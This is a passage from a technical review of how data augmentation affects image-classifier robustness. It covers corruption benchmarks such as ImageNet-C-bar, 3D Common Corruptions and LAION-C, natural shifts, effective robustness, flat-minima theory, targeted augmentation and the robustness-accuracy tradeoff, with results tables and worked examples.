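| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – | – |
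| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian are practically tied on ImageNet-C, but AugMix is more than four points better on the new set. The shares for ANT and the two DeepAugment networks are rougher than the others because Mintun and colleagues downloaded these networks, which were trained differently from the baseline. On CIFAR-10, where all the networks were trained with the same code, the shares were 80% for AutoAugment, 70% for AugMix and 33% for Patch Gaussian.

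Five other networks, including a small vision transformer, do not get their robustness mainly from augmentation. Their errors were between 3.4 points lower and 1.1 points higher on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, so the new corruptions are not simply harder.

The gains on ImageNet-C-bar also come mostly from a few corruptions. The next table gives the errors for individual corruption types, with the two kinds of sparkles averaged.

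| Corruption | Standard | AutoAugment | AugMix | Patch Gaussian | DeepAugment with AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue noise sample | 68.6 | 54.8 | 43.2 | 60.3 | 34.9 |
| Single-frequency pattern | 79.0 | 78.8 | 67.4 | 76.7 | 48.0 |
| Concentric sine waves | 84.7 | 86.5 | 76.3 | 82.1 | 69.7 |
| Checkerboard | 49.4 | 43.8 | 46.1 | 48.5 | 49.8 |
| Plasma noise | 71.7 | 68.3 | 72.2 | 74.1 | 67.9 |
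| Caustic refraction | 42.8 | 43.8 | 39.2 | 42.1 | 39.8 |
| Perlin noise | 34.3 | 33.8 | 32.4 | 34.6 | 30.6 |
| Brown noise | 37.5 | 34.5 | 38.8 | 38.9 | 35.2 |
| Sparkles (two types) | 54.6 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 54.3 | 53.6 |

The first three rows account for about 85% of the total gain, both for AugMix alone and for AugMix combined with DeepAugment. Blue noise sample may not belong in the set, since it scatters dark pixels over the image much as impulse noise scatters extreme ones. Without it, ANT's gain falls from 3.8 points to 0.6. Removing checkerboard as well leaves AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian no better than standard augmentation, while AugMix keeps a gain of about three points.

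Mintun and colleagues nevertheless see reason for optimism, because AugMix and DeepAugment still clearly improve on the baseline and broad schemes tend to transfer better than narrow ones. A scheme with many different operations is more likely to include one similar to an unknown corruption. Adding operations unlike that corruption does little harm, because a network needs only a few examples similar to it. Stylized ImageNet fits this explanation less well, because its images vary widely but only a third of its gain carries over to the new corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that restyling mainly helps with fine-grained corruptions, which are less common in the new set.

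### Newer results on the C-bar sets

Siedel and colleagues also tested their WideResNets on the C-bar versions of CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The table shows the gain in accuracy over standard augmentation, in percentage points.

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | C | C-bar | TinyImageNet: clean | C | C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random erasing | 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.9 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 2.0 | 3.1 | 9.8 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
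| AugMix | 1.2 | 15.0 | 12.0 | 0.4 | 11.5 | 3.0 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 0.8 | 17.2 | 13.3 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| TrivialAugment | 2.2 | 15.6 | 13.8 | 6.1 | 15.0 | 6.4 |
| TrivialAugment, random erasing and noise | 2.2 | 20.2 | 15.6 | 7.3 | 15.7 | 7.9 |
| Generated images only added | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| Full pipeline | 2.1 | 19.8 | 15.6 | 11.1 | 24.6 | 13.7 |

The share of the gain that carries over can vary for the same method. For AugMix, it was 80% on CIFAR-10 and 26% on TinyImageNet. For the two strongest combinations on TinyImageNet, the full pipeline and TrivialAugment with random erasing and noise, it stayed between 46% and 57% across three convolutional networks and a pretrained vision transformer.

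A gain on C-bar can come partly from better overall accuracy. On TinyImageNet, TrivialAugment gained 6.4 points on C-bar and 6.1 on clean images. Mixup with CutMix did slightly better than TrivialAugment on C-bar but scored nine points lower on TinyImageNet-C.

Random erasing improved results six times as much on CIFAR-10-C-bar as on CIFAR-10-C, probably because checkerboards, lines and sparkles also hide parts of the picture. Mintun and colleagues chose these corruptions to differ from those in CIFAR-10-C, but not from every possible augmentation. An engineer who trains with random erasing or noise should check for overlap with the C-bar sets too.

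### 3D Common Corruptions

Another way to obtain different test images is to make the corruptions more realistic. ImageNet-C blurs or fogs a picture without regard to how far away things are. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, use the depth of the scene, so that fog thickens with distance and a lens can focus on the foreground while the background blurs. Their fog formula for a pixel with clean value R at distance d is

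$$I=R\,e^{-\beta d}+A\,(1-e^{-\beta d}),$$

where A is the colour of the fog and β its density. With β = 0.1 per metre, an object 5 metres away keeps 61% of its original light, and one 20 metres away keeps 14%.

The full collection has 20 corruptions, some of which need a complete 3D model of the scene. ImageNet has no depth measurements, so Kar and colleagues estimate depth with a neural network. On a dataset with known depth, a test model's errors on images made with estimated depth had a correlation of 0.79 with its errors on images made with true depth, so the estimates are a usable substitute.

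Methods rank in broadly the same order on ImageNet-C and its 3D counterpart, with some exceptions. ANT has a better mCE than AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two are about equal on the 3D set. Adding DeepAugment to AugMix also helps much less on the 3D set than on ImageNet-C.

### LAION-C

Networks pretrained on web images may have already seen the test corruptions, because nobody chose which corruptions their training data contained. Li and colleagues claim that web images already contain the corruptions in ImageNet-C. They searched LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, for the names of these corruptions and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures. The Fréchet inception distance, computed with a CLIP encoder, was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and their own benchmark, LAION-C. These findings make it plausible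 that networks saw the corruptions during pretraining, but they do not measure how much of a network's score comes from that exposure.

LAION-C has six deliberately artificial distortions, each at five strengths:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar average colour.
- **Glitched** moves strips of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image with short, bent strokes.
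- **Geometric shapes** covers it with up to 1,000 squares, circles and stars.
- **Stickers** pastes up to 1,200 small patches from other photographs onto it.
- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

Li and colleagues grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as "dog", "boat" and "tool", so that people could take the same test. With 273 images per class, the test has about 131,000 distorted images. Nineteen people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table shows percent accuracy for some of the networks and for the people. Random guessing would give about 6%.

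| Classifier | Average | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, very large transformer | 67.5 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 |
| ViT-L, CLIP pretraining | 57.8 | 52.6 | 49.8 | 68.2 | 98.6 | 55.4 | 22.4 |
| BEiT-v2-L, transformer | 47.7 | 52.4 | 44.8 | 63.2 | 70.2 | 11.8 | 43.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 19.9 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 |
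| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 |

The best networks match people on the first three distortions and easily beat them on the other three. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have made real progress with unexpected images. But the networks may not be recognising the object. Stickers hide 66% to 92% of it, depending on the strength of the distortion, and they suspect that some networks rely on the remaining background. The networks' mistakes also agree only modestly with people's.

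The individual columns are more informative than the average because two networks can rank in opposite order on distortions that seem alike. Shapes and stickers both cover the object, but ViT-L does far better than BEiT-v2-L with shapes and far worse with stickers.

LAION-C is most useful for comparing encoders pretrained on web images. The corruptions in ImageNet-C can still be unfamiliar to a network trained only on ImageNet or on an engineer's own photographs, and they are much closer than LAION-C's to what a camera produces. Random erasing and CutMix probably overlap with LAION-C's shapes and stickers, so LAION-C should be checked against the training augmentations like the other test sets.

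### The overlap test

Comparing a classifier with and without the suspicious operations shows how much of its score depends on them. The engineer can proceed as follows:

1. List every training operation and print a sample of the final training images.
2. Place these images beside examples of each test corruption and mark any pair that looks alike. The minimal sample distance can help to find pairs, but it is unreliable for brightness, pixelation and compression.
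3. Train a second version without the marked operations, changing nothing else.
4. Test the baseline and both versions on clean images, on the usual corruptions and on a set that resembles neither the training images nor the usual corruptions. Several runs of each are necessary, because the share that carries over is a ratio of two differences and becomes very uncertain when the gains are small.
5. Recalculate the average without the corruption that improved most. ANT's result on ImageNet-C-bar would not have survived this step.

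Efe and Temizel (2026) give a recent example of the third step in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*. Their classifier inspects products for missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. They test it on images that are up to 60% darker or in which the product appears up to 15% smaller, as might happen when a lamp ages or a camera moves. Their full training recipe includes brightness changes and zooming out over the same ranges, so they also train a version without zooming out or any changes to brightness, contrast or sharpness.

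Their score, AUROC, is the probability that the classifier rates a random faulty product as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Training | Clean images (%) | Altered and clean images mixed (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 94.9 | 94.1 | 0.8 |
| Without overlapping operations | 93.2 | 92.5 | 0.7 |

The drop is almost the same in both versions, so the overlapping operations do not explain the classifier's robustness here. They raise both scores by about 1.7 points, a gain in general accuracy. Efe and Temizel base their claim of robustness only on the second version. That version was still trained with blur, noise and compression, and its encoder had been pretrained on a large image collection that probably included dark pictures and small objects. Efe and Temizel make no claim about real changes in lighting or camera position, since actual low light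 adds sensor noise and uneven illumination.

If the score falls sharply without the overlapping operations, the engineer can still train with them. At the hypothetical recycling plant, the engineer would still install the version trained with hue shifts. But its accuracy on tinted images is evidence only about tinted images, so the engineer needs other tests for dust on the lens.

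## Testing on naturally occurring shifts

Natural distribution shifts come from how people collected the images. Augmentation has helped most with shifts in texture or sharpness, and much less when the objects or scenes differ.

| Test set | Contents | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure | 1,000, as in ImageNet |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions | 200 from ImageNet |
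| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 200 from ImageNet |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 1,000, as in ImageNet |
| ObjectNet | Objects in varied scenes, often in unusual poses | 113 shared with ImageNet |
| WILDS | Ten datasets of field data, including wildlife-camera pictures, satellite images and tissue slides | Its own |

How researchers select test images affects the scores. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 do little better than chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate networks, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The trend changes at ResNet-50's accuracy because the test set contains only images that ResNet-50 misclassified.

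### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues plotted the ImageNet accuracy of 78 standard networks against their accuracy on each natural test set. The points lay close to a line, which explained nearly all of the variation on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet. A method that raises clean accuracy therefore usually raises accuracy on these sets too, even if it does not specifically address the shift.

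Effective robustness removes this effect:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big),$$

where β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a standard network with clean accuracy x. Taori and colleagues fit the line after converting each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a/(1 − a)), because the points then lie closer to a straight line.

Suppose that the fitted line for some test set is

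$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x)=0.9\,\mathrm{logit}(x)-0.5.$$

A network with 76% clean accuracy has a logit of ln(0.76/0.24) ≈ 1.153. The line gives 0.9 × 1.153 − 0.5 ≈ 0.537, which converts to a predicted accuracy of 1/(1 + e^(−0.537)) ≈ 63.1% on the shifted test set. If the network scores exactly 63.1% there, its effective robustness is zero.

Effective robustness can rise while accuracy falls, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is how much a method changes a network's accuracy on the shifted data. The next table shows three invented augmentation methods applied to this network.

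| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Predicted shifted accuracy (%) | Actual shifted accuracy (%) | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 0 | – |
| Method A | 80 | 67.9 | 67.0 | −0.9 | +3.9 |
| Method B | 72 | 58.7 | 62.0 | +3.3 | −1.1 |
| Method C | 77 | 64.3 | 66.0 | +1.7 | +2.9 |

Only method C has a positive score on both measures. Method A is still worth using because it makes fewer mistakes on both kinds of image, but its benefit is general accuracy. Method B makes more mistakes on both kinds of image.

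Adversarial training behaved like method B on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a test that counts a video frame as correct only if the network also classifies nearby frames correctly. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them averaged 8.5 points lower accuracy than the standard network.

An engineer with a new dataset needs several baseline networks to fit such a line. Training the same network on fractions of the data may be a quick way to get them. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on subsets ranging from half to one thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy fell but the networks stayed on the ImageNetV2 line.

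### The evidence against transfer

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks under 213 conditions, including 86 networks with a robustness method, such as augmentation or adversarial training, and 30 trained on much more data. With the standard networks excluded, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. The correlation was close to zero for ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, and between 0.5 and 0.6 for single video frames.

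Their figures for ResNet-50 show how little of the gain transferred.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Average accuracy under corruption (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.8 |
| ImageNet and Stylized ImageNet | 74.6 | 47.9 | +0.6 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | −0.5 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 53.9 | +0.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.1 |

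DeepAugment with AugMix raised accuracy under corruption by almost 17 points but effective robustness by less than one point. Several standard ResNet-50s from different sources in the same list have effective robustness between −0.8 and +0.3, so most of the differences in the last column are no larger than the variation between standard networks.

One exception was a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images, which was 6.3 percentage points more accurate than a standard ResNet-50 on frames from YouTube videos and had an effective robustness of 5.4 points. Compression in the videos may explain the gain. However, the augmentation methods that helped on these frames did not help consistently on other natural test sets.

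Only larger and more varied training sets improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, which fits the evidence that pretraining is the stronger source of natural robustness. Even that gain was small and unreliable: on ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had −0.2 points.

### The evidence for transfer

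Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed this conclusion with four new datasets. To build ImageNet-R, they searched mainly on Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon". Paid workers and then graduate students removed wrong matches. ImageNet's own annotators had instructions to exclude paintings and drawings, so most of the styles in ImageNet-R are rare in the ImageNet training set. To build Real Blurry Images, the researchers searched for class names with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes.

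The table combines their results with those in the supplementary material to *The Many Faces of Robustness*. All values are error rates in percent, and the networks are ResNet-50s unless labeled otherwise. The artificial blurs are the four in ImageNet-C.

| Training or network | ImageNet-R | Artificial blur | Real blur | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.9 | 65 | 58.7 | 97.8 |
| Stylized images | 58.5 | 61 | 56.7 | 98.0 |
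| AugMix | 58.9 | 54 | 54.4 | 96.2 |
| DeepAugment | 57.8 | 55 | 54.2 | 96.5 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.2 | 45 | 51.7 | 96.1 |
| Pretraining on 21,000 classes | 62.8 | 59 | 54.8 | 88.6 |
| ResNet-152, standard | 58.7 | 58 | 54.3 | 93.9 |

On ImageNet-R, DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error by 10.7 percentage points. Error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes hardly changed (from 7.9% to 8.0%), so better general accuracy cannot explain the gain.

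Every augmentation method in the table also helped on real blur, but less than on artificial blur. AugMix lowered the error by 11 points on artificial blur and 4.3 on real blur, and the combination lowered it by 20 and 7.0 points. In both cases, the gain on real blur was a little over a third of the gain on artificial blur. With 1,000 photographs, each error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so AugMix, DeepAugment, pretraining and the larger network are practically tied on real blur, and the combination's lead over them is uncertain.

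Augmentation barely helped on ImageNet-A, where pretraining and a larger network were more effective. The gain of one or two points from AugMix and DeepAugment is hard to interpret because ImageNet-A contains photographs that a particular ResNet-50 got wrong. Another network might do slightly better on them without being more robust.

The other two datasets separate the causes of a natural shift. StreetView StoreFronts shows 20 types of business. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks on its 2019 pictures from North America and tested them on pictures from other years, an older camera and France. The standard network's error was 27.2% on pictures like those in training, at most 28.6% on those from other years or the older camera, and 56.7% on those from France. AugMix lowered the error in France by 1.3 points, while DeepAugment raised it by 2.4. French shopfronts differ architecturally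 from North American ones, and neither method imitates that difference.

DeepFashion Remixed varies the size, visibility and viewpoint of clothing in photographs. Pictures can contain several garments, so the score is mean average precision, for which higher is better. AugMix raised the average score on the shifted pictures from 55.1 to 57.3 and the score on ordinary ones from 77.6 to 80.4, so the gap between them did not shrink.

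### Where the two studies disagree

The two groups' measurements are largely compatible. When Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their study, the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on that dataset, but none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Hendrycks and colleagues also found no method that helped on every shift.

Hendrycks and colleagues present their results as evidence against the hypothesis that robustness methods cannot help with natural shifts. Taori and colleagues claim something weaker than that hypothesis, that these methods often help little or not at all. The groups do disagree about how far to trust ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness, while Taori and colleagues argue that an average over corruptions does not measure robustness comprehensively.

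The blur results support using ImageNet-C to predict performance on real versions of its corruptions, although blur is only one of them. The shopfront results are evidence against using it to predict performance in another country. Mintun and colleagues found that augmentation helps most with corruptions that look similar to the training images, which could explain why the two studies' results differ.

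ImageNetV2 may also be poorly suited to detecting an effect of augmentation. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that correcting for statistical bias in how ImageNetV2 was built reduces the accuracy drop from 11–14 points to 3.6 points. If that estimate is right, only a small part of the drop comes from a real shift that augmentation could repair.

In 2025, Jeon and colleagues reported a more favourable result for augmentation. AugMix, RandAugment and AutoAugment did best overall across their controlled and real datasets, ahead of methods designed specifically for generalisation. Methods that helped with one type of shift also tended to help with others. Combining shifts usually made the task harder, but adding easier shifts to a much harder one made little further difference.

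These findings are consistent with the failure on French shopfronts. Jeon and colleagues compare methods by their average over many shifts, and a method can have the best average while doing little for a particular shift. They also trained on each dataset's own images, whereas the ImageNet networks were given no further training before most of their natural tests.

### The flat-minima explanation

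Yoo and Yoon, in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, propose a general reason why augmentation should help under any shift. A minimum of the training loss is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. Their argument has three steps:

1. A small change to an image affects the network's output in the same way as some small change to its parameters.
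2. Suppose that augmentation can produce every image within a certain distance of each training image. Training then lowers the loss throughout that neighbourhood, so the loss also stays low for a range of nearby parameters, and the minimum is flatter.
3. A flatter minimum gives a lower upper bound on the loss under a new distribution.

With D for the distribution of the original training images and T for that of the test images, the bound is

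$$\mathcal{E}_T<\hat{\mathcal{E}}_{\text{aug}}+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Div}(D,T)+\max_k\sqrt{\frac{v_k\log(N/v_k)+\log(M/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The left side is the expected loss on test images, and the first term on the right is the average loss on the augmented training images. In the last term, N is the number of training samples and δ is the probability that the bound fails. M is the number of regions needed to cover all possible parameter values, and v measures the complexity of each region. Augmentation that covers a wider neighbourhood lowers M, which lowers the bound.

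The middle term is a problem for the claim about general shifts. It is defined by

$$\mathrm{Div}(D,T)=2\sup_A\big|P_D(A)-P_T(A)\big|,$$

where A can be any set of images. If all the training images are photographs and all the test images are sketches, let A be the set of all photographs. Its probability is 1 in training and 0 in testing, so half the divergence is 1. A classification error can never exceed 1, so the bound then provides no information. Augmentation cannot reduce this term either, because D refers to the images before augmentation.

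Step 2 also requires that the altered images can fill the neighbourhood of the original in every direction. Gaussian noise can do this. AugMix draws only about a dozen random numbers per image, and a small CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, so AugMix cannot move the image in most directions.

Yoo and Yoon measured how many altered images lie within a given distance of the original, and compared this with robustness. In the table, "close" means within a distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 40 on ImageNet. Lower scores are better on the two corruption benchmarks. PACS and OfficeHome measure accuracy on a medium absent from training, such as sketches or clip art, so higher scores are better.

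| Augmentation | Close on CIFAR-100 (%) | CIFAR-100-C | Close on ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | – | 59.1 | – | 69.4 | 79.8 | 68.2 |
| AugMix | 9.9 | 42.6 | 1.1 | 69.3 | 82.1 | 68.5 |
| RandAugment | 3.8 | 46.6 | 0.3 | 66.9 | 83.4 | 67.4 |
| PixMix | 0.1 | 35.1 | 0.5 | 61.5 | 79.5 | 63.7 |
| DeepAugment | 0.01 | 62.3 | 1.1 | 56.7 | 64.4 | 44.7 |
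| StyleAug | 0 | 70.9 | 0.01 | 75.5 | 83.7 | 64.5 |

Some results fit the theory. Of the five methods tested on CIFAR-100, only the three with at least a few close images improved robustness. The same three gave flatter minima on all three of the study's flatness measures.

Yoo and Yoon also claim that more close images bring a larger gain, but their table contradicts this. On CIFAR-100, PixMix has far fewer close images than AugMix and a much lower error. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment have the same share of close images, yet only DeepAugment improves on the baseline.

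The theory fits changes of medium less well. StyleAug, which randomises the style of each image, has almost no close images but the best score on PACS. On OfficeHome, only AugMix beat the baseline, and its gain of 0.3 points is too small to mean much without knowing how much scores vary between runs.

DeepAugment's loss of 23.5 points on OfficeHome is hard to reconcile with its success on ImageNet-R. Part of the reason may be that Yoo and Yoon applied the method differently. Their DeepAugment network also did slightly worse than a network with standard training on CIFAR-10-C, where Calian and colleagues found that the method gave a large improvement.

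### Augmentation aimed at a known shift

An engineer who knows how new images will differ from the training images can choose augmentations to match. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) tests this approach on two image datasets from WILDS. The augmentations randomise features that vary between image sources and don't reliably indicate the class, while preserving features that help identify the class, even if those also vary between sources.

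In wildlife pictures, the rocks and trees behind an animal depend on where the camera stands. A network that memorises them will fail at a new site. But the background also shows the habitat, which helps identify the animal because some species live in forest and others on grassland. The targeted method pastes each animal onto a background from a camera that has recorded the same species. This varies the scenery and largely preserves the link between species and habitat. ForAug, which picks backgrounds at random, would weaken that link.

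The stains that hospitals use on tissue slides differ slightly in colour. The shape and arrangement of the cells can show whether there is a tumour, but the exact shade does not. The method therefore randomly varies the stain colours without changing the cell structure.

The next table shows results for familiar and new sources. The wildlife score is macro F1, which accounts for both missed animals and false identifications and weights every species equally. The tissue score is accuracy in percent.

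| Training | Wildlife: familiar cameras | Wildlife: new cameras | Tissue: familiar hospitals | Tissue: new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 46.5 | 30.2 | 89.3 | 65.2 |
| Mixup | 45.5 | 28.9 | 86.9 | 69.4 |
| CutMix | 45.2 | 28.4 | 84.7 | 60.9 |
| RandAugment | 48.9 | 33.3 | 94.9 | 75.3 |
| Targeted augmentation | 50.2 | 36.5 | 96.7 | 90.5 |

Targeted augmentation raised the score on new wildlife cameras by 6.3 points, about twice as much as RandAugment. At the new hospital it raised accuracy by 25.3 points, compared with 10.1 for RandAugment. It also had the best scores on familiar sources. DeepCORAL and IRM, two methods meant to make a network rely on the same features at every source, scored slightly below standard training at the new hospital.

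RandAugment is still a reasonable choice when nobody knows what will change, since it improved every score in the table. Targeted augmentation requires someone who understands both the images and their sources. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025) uses targeted augmentation to alter an image's frequencies as well as its pixels.

The belt colour and lamp tint may differ between the hypothetical recycling plant and the company's other sites. The engineer could paste items onto pictures of other belts and vary the tint within the 15-degree limit found earlier, which hardly affects the labels.

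Test images should come from whole sites that the network has never seen. Without augmentation, the tissue classifier was 89.3% accurate at familiar hospitals but only 65.2% accurate at the new one, and testing on a random sample of slides from the familiar hospitals would not have revealed this drop. If the engineer has images from enough plants, they can reserve one plant for choosing the settings and another for the final test. They should also test the baseline on the same images, because the bottles at a new plant may simply be dirtier or more badly crushed, and therefore harder to classify.

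## Weighing robustness gains against clean accuracy

Augmentation can improve a classifier's accuracy on both clean and corrupted images, or improve one at the expense of the other. The 2019 comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues contains a case of each. The table gives the average error for these cases on CIFAR-10, in percent, over four networks.

| Training | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
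| Standard augmentation | 5.4 | 29.0 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 12.5 |
| Adversarial training | 17.3 | 27.2 |
| CutMix | 5.0 | 30.3 |

AugMix lowers error on both clean and corrupted images, so it involves no trade-off. Adversarial training raises accuracy on corrupted images by less than two points and lowers clean accuracy by twelve. CutMix slightly improves clean accuracy but reduces accuracy under corruption. These results depend on the settings as well as the method. When Kireev and colleagues used much smaller perturbations, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points and raised accuracy under corruption by almost nine.

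### Why correct labels do not prevent a loss

False labels can reduce accuracy, but clean accuracy can fall even when every label is true. This is puzzling because a person can recognise both the original and the altered image, so an accurate and robust classifier must exist. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) attribute the loss to limited training data. Many different functions fit a finite training set perfectly, and adding altered examples can change which one training selects.

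They show this with linear regression, where the model predicts a number from three features:

$$y=\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2+\theta_3x_3.$$

When there are fewer examples than parameters, many parameter values fit the data exactly. The procedure picks the minimum-norm fit, the one with the smallest sum of squared parameters. Neural networks also have more parameters than they need, and their training favours some fits over others, though not by this simple rule.

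Suppose the true parameters are (2, 0, 2) and the only training example is x = (0, 0, 1), for which y = 2. The minimum-norm fit is (0, 0, 2). Now add the altered example (1, 1, 0), whose correct value is also 2. The new fit must also satisfy θ₁ + θ₂ = 2, and its norm is smallest when θ₁ and θ₂ are equal, which gives (1, 1, 2). The first parameter is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct at 0, is now wrong.

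If the features are uncorrelated and average zero, the average squared error on new data is

$$L=\lambda_1(\theta_1-2)^2+\lambda_2\,\theta_2^2+\lambda_3(\theta_3-2)^2,$$

where each λ is the average square of that feature. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the altered example halves the error, from 4 to 2. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 5, it raises the error from 4 to 6, because the mistake is now in a feature that varies a lot. Writing θ* for the true parameters, and assuming that the first two add up to a positive number, the altered example does harm exactly when

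$$\lambda_2(\theta_1^*-3\theta_2^*)>\lambda_1(3\theta_1^*-\theta_2^*).$$

Here this means that λ₂ is more than three times λ₁.

The general result has the same structure. Let Σ be the matrix of average products of the features, v the part of the true parameters that the fit gains from the altered data, and w the part it still lacks. The reduction in error is then

$$L_{\text{standard}}-L_{\text{augmented}}=v^{\top}\Sigma v+2\,w^{\top}\Sigma v.$$

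The term with v alone is never negative, but the other term can be. In the example, v = (1, 1, 0) and w = (1, −1, 0), so the terms are 6 and −8, and the error rises by 2.

Augmentation cannot do this harm when all the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, or when the augmented data determine every parameter. If the training set also included (1, −1, 0) with its correct value of 2, the fit would be exactly right. More data should therefore reduce the harm. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and standard training shrank when they trained networks on larger subsets of CIFAR-10. This counts against earlier theories that no classifier can be both accurate and robust, since those theories imply a gap even with unlimited data.

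### Robust self-training with unlabelled images

The same analysis suggests a remedy that uses unlabelled images. It is called robust self-training:

1. The engineer trains an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. This network assigns labels to a large collection of unlabelled images.
3. A new network trains on both collections, with one loss for the original images and another for their altered versions.

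In the regression example, unlabelled inputs show that the second feature varies more than the first. Among the fits with θ₁ + θ₂ = 2, the method picks the one whose predictions on those inputs stay closest to the ordinary fit. That fit is about (1.67, 0.33, 2), and its error is 0.67, below both 4 and 6. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the method never has a higher clean error than the ordinary fit.

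They also tested self-training on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images. Random rotations and shifts raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.1%. Adding self-training raised it to 95.8%, and raised accuracy under the worst rotation and shift for each image from 67.7% to 70.9%. Training on adversarial pixel changes of up to 8/255 had lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, and self-training recovered a little more than half of that loss, bringing it to 91.8%.

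Some of this improvement may come from having more images, because ordinary self-training on the same collection reached 96.4% clean accuracy. The experiments also did not include fog, blur or other common corruptions. The method is still attractive for a camera already in use, which produces unlabelled images at almost no cost.

### Capacity and training time

As the ForAug results suggested, a small network may lack the capacity for strong augmentation and so may lose accuracy on clean images. The All Convolutional Network, an older design and the least accurate of the four networks in the 2019 comparison, fits this explanation. Its clean error rose from 6.1% to 6.5% with AugMix and to 6.6% with AutoAugment, while both methods lowered the clean error of the other three networks.

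Network size does not reliably predict how much augmentation will improve clean accuracy. In *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?* (Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk, 2020), RandAugment raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 7.4 points for a narrow WideResNet and by 4.5 points for one five times as wide. The wide network still performed better on CIFAR-10 with RandAugment, with clean accuracy of 97.3% against 95.8% and error under corruption of 13.2% against 15.9%. A larger network can therefore improve both clean accuracy and accuracy under corruption, if slower classification is acceptable.

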